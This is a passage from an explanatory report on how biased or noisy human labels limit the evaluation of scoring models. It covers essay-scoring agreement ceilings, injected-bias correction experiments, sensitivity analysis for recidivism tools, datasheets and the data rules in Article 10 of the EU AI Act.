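With $r = 0.5$, a perfect model reaches about 0.82. A model whose errors are as large as one human scorer's reaches $\sqrt{r\rho}$, or about 0.58. The same limits hold approximately for quadratic weighted kappa if the model's marks have the same average and spread as the labels.

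Uto calculated both limits for two public essay collections, ASAP and ELLIPSE, and compared the limits with the performance of existing models. The figures are kappas, averaged over eight essay topics in ASAP and six writing skills in ELLIPSE.

| | ASAP (school essays) | ELLIPSE (English learners) |
|---|---|---|
| Two human scorers with each other | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| A model as accurate as one scorer | 0.805 | 0.577 |
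| A perfect model | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| A standard BERT model | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| A stronger published model | 0.817 | 0.685 |

The published models' developers used slightly different test set-ups, so the last row is only a rough comparison.

A model's agreement with the averaged human label can be higher than the agreement between two people, which teams often treat as the limit. Both people's marks contain random error, and averaging them removes some of it. The BERT model exceeded the two scorers' agreement on the English learners' essays but was still less accurate than a single human scorer would be. For Kwako and Ormerod's essay model, the scorers' agreement of 0.745 implies a limit of about 0.80 for a single scorer and 0.92 for a perfect model. Their model reached 0.864, but the formula behind these limits doesn't account for the third scorer who settled disagreements in that data.

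The calculation assumes that scorers' errors are unrelated to one another. Uto warns that if scorers share a bias, the real ceiling may be lower. Suppose half the essays are by girls, the girls write as well as the boys, and every scorer takes a point off the girls' essays. If true scores and random errors both have a standard deviation of one point, the two scorers correlate at 0.56 and the formula gives a ceiling of 0.85. A model that knows every essay's true quality reaches 0.76. A model that has also learned to take a point off girls' essays reaches 0.85, so the formula's ceiling here is the limit for a model that shares the scorers' bias.

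### Experiments that add the bias on purpose

Researchers who develop corrections often avoid the problem of biased test labels by creating the bias themselves. They start with data that they assume is clean, corrupt some of the labels, apply the correction, and compare the result with the original labels. Isley and colleagues did this with admissions scores, and Jiang and Nachum with handwritten digits.

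Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, tested six correction methods this way on nine public datasets. In one version they switched some labels in a chosen group to "yes". In another they also switched some labels outside the group to "no". They then trained models on the original, corrupted and corrected labels.

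The method that restored the most labels has a set of models vote on each case and changes the labels that disagree most strongly with the vote, but a model trained on the result was hardly better than one trained on the corrupted data. A method based on clusters of similar cases restored fewer labels and reduced the gap between groups the most, but it lowered accuracy considerably. A third method, which changes a label only when two very different models agree, gave the best balance.

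One possible reason is that counting restored labels mostly measures how well a method leaves correct labels alone. If bias has corrupted 50 of 1,000 labels, doing nothing leaves 95% of them right. A method that repairs 40 of the 50 but spoils 60 good labels leaves 93% right. It scores lower even though it has removed most of the bias, assuming its own mistakes fall evenly across groups. Measuring the gap between groups is not enough by itself either. As Oliveira e Silva and colleagues point out, a model that produces wrong "yes" answers at the same rate in both groups counts as fair however high that rate is.

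They also tried correcting the test labels with the same method as the training labels, which a team without clean data might be tempted to do. The fairness results were close to those on the original labels, but three of the six methods made the models look more accurate than they were. When a method makes the same mistake in the training and test labels, a model that repeats the mistake will tend to be counted as correct.

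These experiments are good at exposing weak methods, because a correction that can't undo a simple bias of known strength probably won't undo a real one. Success shows only that the method can undo the pattern the researchers chose. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues picked the group and the "yes" label arbitrarily in each dataset, and accept that the results may not resemble real discrimination. If the starting labels were already biased, a method would also score well by restoring that bias. For example, if admissions officers had undervalued some applicants, the labels treated as correct would contain that error.

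A developer can set a harder test of the method by adding a bias that breaks its assumptions. For Jiang and Nachum's reweighting, a useful test would be to lower only mothers' labels and leave other women's unchanged. If the method still helps, the developer has more reason to trust it on real labels.

### How much bias would overturn the result

A team without trusted labels can still use sensitivity analysis to ask how wrong its labels would have to be to change its conclusion. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) developed a version for tools that predict whether someone will reoffend. Developers train and test these tools on arrests as a stand-in for offences. On two real criminal justice datasets, the researchers found that even a small bias in the labels could call a conclusion about fairness into question.

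As a simplified example, suppose a tool scores 1,000 people from a heavily policed area and 1,000 from a lightly policed one. In each area, it flags 240 of the 400 people whom police later rearrest and 180 of the 600 whom they don't. The false positive rate is 180/600, or 30%, in both areas, so the tool looks fair.

Now suppose the records are right for the heavily policed area, but in the other area $x$ of the 600 people reoffended without being caught. Those people don't belong in the calculation, because flagging them would have been correct. If the tool flagged all of them, the true false positive rate is $(180-x)/(600-x)$. If it flagged none of them, the rate is $180/(600-x)$. For $x = 40$, or one person in every 15, the true rate is between 25% and 32%. If it is 25%, the tool would flag innocent people five percentage points more often in the heavily policed area than in the other.

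That is the worst case for the heavily policed area. The team might think it more likely that the tool flagged hidden offenders 60% of the time, as often as it flagged those police caught. Then 40 hidden offenders would lower the rate only to 28%, and a five-point gap would require 86, or one in seven.

The second assumption makes the tool look much safer, but nothing in the arrest records supports it. People who avoid arrest may differ from those who don't. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) reproduces Fogliato and colleagues' results with software that makes it easy to vary the assumptions, and warns that unrealistic ones can give a false sense of security. A reviewer should therefore ask first for the widest range, and then for a reason behind each assumption that narrows it.

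Outside evidence can show whether the bias needed to overturn a result is plausible. That evidence could come from surveys of offending like the ones in Seattle for arrests, or from blind rescoring for essays. Suppose a fairness result would change only if scorers had wrongly failed at least 15% of one group's good essays. If rescoring suggests that they wrongly failed 2%, the result is fairly safe.

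### What accurate labels leave unsolved

Even if every label is right, the features may be less informative about some people than others. Suppose a firm has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 40 in each group could do the job. In group A, work history separates them fairly well, since 35 of the 50 people with a strong history could do the job, compared with 5 of the other 50. People in group B mostly worked informally, so their files are blank, and the best available estimate for each of them is 40%. A model that accepts anyone with a better than even chance takes 50 people from group A and nobody from group B. Relabelling can't help because the labels are already right, so the firm needs another source of information, such as a short work test.

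Accurate labels also record the effects of past unfairness. If pupils at badly funded schools write weaker essays, correct marks will show a gap, and so will a model that learns from them. That gap is useful if the school system uses the scores to give weak writers extra teaching, but if it uses them to allocate places at selective schools, it puts pupils from badly funded schools at a further disadvantage. When groups really differ, the impossibility result also means that no imperfect model can be fair by every measure, so someone has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most.

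Some disagreements between scorers are about the concept itself. Li and colleagues give the example of a hiring committee whose members have different values and so disagree about who is qualified. Averaging their scores doesn't settle the matter. Suppose half of a group of teachers mark essays for argument and half for grammar:

| Essay | Mark for argument | Mark for grammar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
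| First | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Third | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

A model trained on the averages ranks the third essay highest, although none of the teachers would rank it first. The school has to choose a definition of good writing or report two scores.

Finally, people change their behaviour after training ends, sometimes because of the model. If a scoring model gives higher marks to long essays because good writers used to write more, teachers will find out and tell pupils to write more. Length will then stop being a sign of quality, even though the old labels were correct for the old essays. Smart Check had a related problem when it passed a fairness test on one year's applications but failed on a later set. The only way to notice such a change is to keep labelling new cases, including some chosen at random rather than by the model.

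### Is a biased model easier to fix than a biased person?

Despite the remaining problems, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on both the knee study and the health-cost study, argued against leaving scoring to people in a 2019 New York Times article. He compared the health-cost study with an earlier experiment in which he and Marianne Bertrand sent employers invented résumés under names common among white or Black Americans. Detecting the employers' bias took months of sending applications and waiting for replies, while the health-cost study found the tool's bias by analyzing existing records. The tool's developer could then change it, but nobody knows how to reliably remove prejudice from thousands of recruiters.

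Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein made a legal version of the argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). A manager accused of discrimination can give a false reason for a decision, or may not know the true one. With a model, an investigator can examine the training data and the target, change one detail of an application, and see what happens to the score. They add that this is possible only if the developer keeps the data and the model and lets investigators see them.

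The evidence on AI scorers supports much of the case for testing the finished score, since it is easy to run and repeat a name test on a model, changing only the name in the input and comparing the scores. Changing what the health tool was trained to predict also removed most of its measured bias.

But a model is easier to investigate only for someone who has access to it. Obermeyer and colleagues had that access, but a rejected job applicant usually doesn't. A model can also do more damage than one person can. Ten recruiters with different prejudices may leave an applicant a chance somewhere, but if ten firms buy the same model, it can reject the same applicant at all of them.

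Mullainathan's argument is most convincing for bias that depends on a detail an investigator can change, such as a name. To check whether the scores are right, the investigator also needs to know the correct answers, which are just as hard to get when the scorer is a model rather than a person. Fixing a model isn't always easy either. Amsterdam had full access to Smart Check and still abandoned it. The fairest comparison tests the model and the people it would replace on the same cases, against the same trusted labels.

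### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer who has to approve a scoring model usually gets figures for accuracy and agreement between scorers. Neither is much help in judging label bias, so the reviewer should ask for evidence that fits each of the developer's claims.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The labels are fair | Scorers agree with one another | Name tests or blind rescoring of a sample |
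| The correction worked | It repaired bias that the developer had added | The model matches trusted labels better than before |
| The model treats groups equally | Equal error rates on the original labels | Equal error rates on trusted labels, or a sensitivity analysis |
| The model is better than people | It agrees with people's scores | Both face the same test against trusted labels or a later outcome |
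| The model still works | Results from before its release | Results on a recent random sample |

The test also needs enough essays. Suppose a model wrongly fails 10% of the good essays in one group and 20% in another. For that difference to reach twice its typical random error, the developer needs about 100 good essays from each group. If half the essays are good, that means about 200 trusted marks per group. A finding of "no significant difference" in 30 essays is therefore very weak evidence that the model treats the groups equally.

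The reviewer also needs to know where the labels came from. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that a dataset's creators record this in a datasheet, a standard set of questions they answer in writing. The creators explain why they made the dataset, what is missing from it, who collected it and how much those people were paid, how they cleaned and labelled it, whether they kept the raw data, and what it should not be used for.

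For a scoring model, the most useful attachments to a datasheet are the exact question that scorers answered, the individual marks before averaging, an anonymous code for each scorer, and a list of every later correction. With these, a reviewer can check the developer's corrections and undo any that seem mistaken. But the creators write the datasheet themselves, so it can't report biases they never looked for.

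### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Datasheets are voluntary, but European law will require some of the same information. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers the data behind "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in education, hiring, public services and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026, developers must manage their training and test data in a way that suits the system's purpose. Their procedures have to cover, among other things:

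- where the data came from and, for personal data, why someone originally collected it
- how the developer labelled and cleaned it
- what the developer assumes the data measure
- which biases could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and what the developer does to detect, prevent and reduce them
- which gaps in the data could prevent the developer from complying, and how to fill them

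The data must also suit the system's purpose, adequately represent the people concerned, and reflect the place and setting where people will use it. The law requires the data to be free of errors and gaps only "to the best extent possible".

The item about assumptions may be the most important for label bias. If a developer has to write down that cost stands in for illness, for example, a reviewer can challenge that assumption. But Article 10 doesn't specify a fairness measure, a maximum acceptable gap, or a method such as blind rescoring, so a developer could write at length about bias without testing the labels against anything better.

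These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk as part of a regulated product, such as some medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

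The same regulation changed the rules on sensitive data. A developer can't compare error rates by ethnicity without knowing people's ethnicity, which European privacy law makes difficult to collect or use. An exception for developers of high-risk systems has moved from Article 10 to a new Article 4a, which extends it to organisations that use such systems and to developers and users of other AI. They may process sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, and if other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, wouldn't be enough. Developers can already rely on this exception while they prepare for the later deadlines.

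Some of the safeguards could make good testing harder. Developers can't let other parties access the sensitive data, so an outside reviewer may have to rely on the developer's own analysis. Developers must also delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. If the population changes a year later, they may have to collect everyone's ethnicity again to check whether the correction still works.

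### What practitioners do now

*Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 people in 24 EU countries who work on machine-learning products. The researchers started recruiting in November 2024 through their own contacts and online groups, so the sample may not be typical. Almost 30% of respondents worked for organisations with more than 1,000 employees.

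The most common work on data quality was filling in missing values, which 66% of respondents did. Half checked data for accuracy. When asked about problems, 41% mentioned a lack of documentation and 30% mentioned biased data. The other 70% may include people whose teams had biased labels but never tested them. People who worked on fair representation of groups were much more likely to report biased data (a correlation of 0.58). Wang and colleagues think this is probably because teams adopt these measures where the problem is most visible.

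Respondents who worked with their organisation's legal team were familiar with an average of 3.8 aspects of the rules on personal data, compared with 1.9 for those who didn't. Working with lawyers may teach people the rules, but heavily regulated firms may also be more likely to employ lawyers and train their staff. Wang and colleagues recommend giving every project a named legal contact, which requires few resources whichever explanation is correct.

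They also recommend checking for bias while designing the dataset, since later fixes can't undo choices made during collection. Few teams seem to do this. In their answers about designing and collecting data, respondents mentioned relevance 86 times and fairness 23 times.
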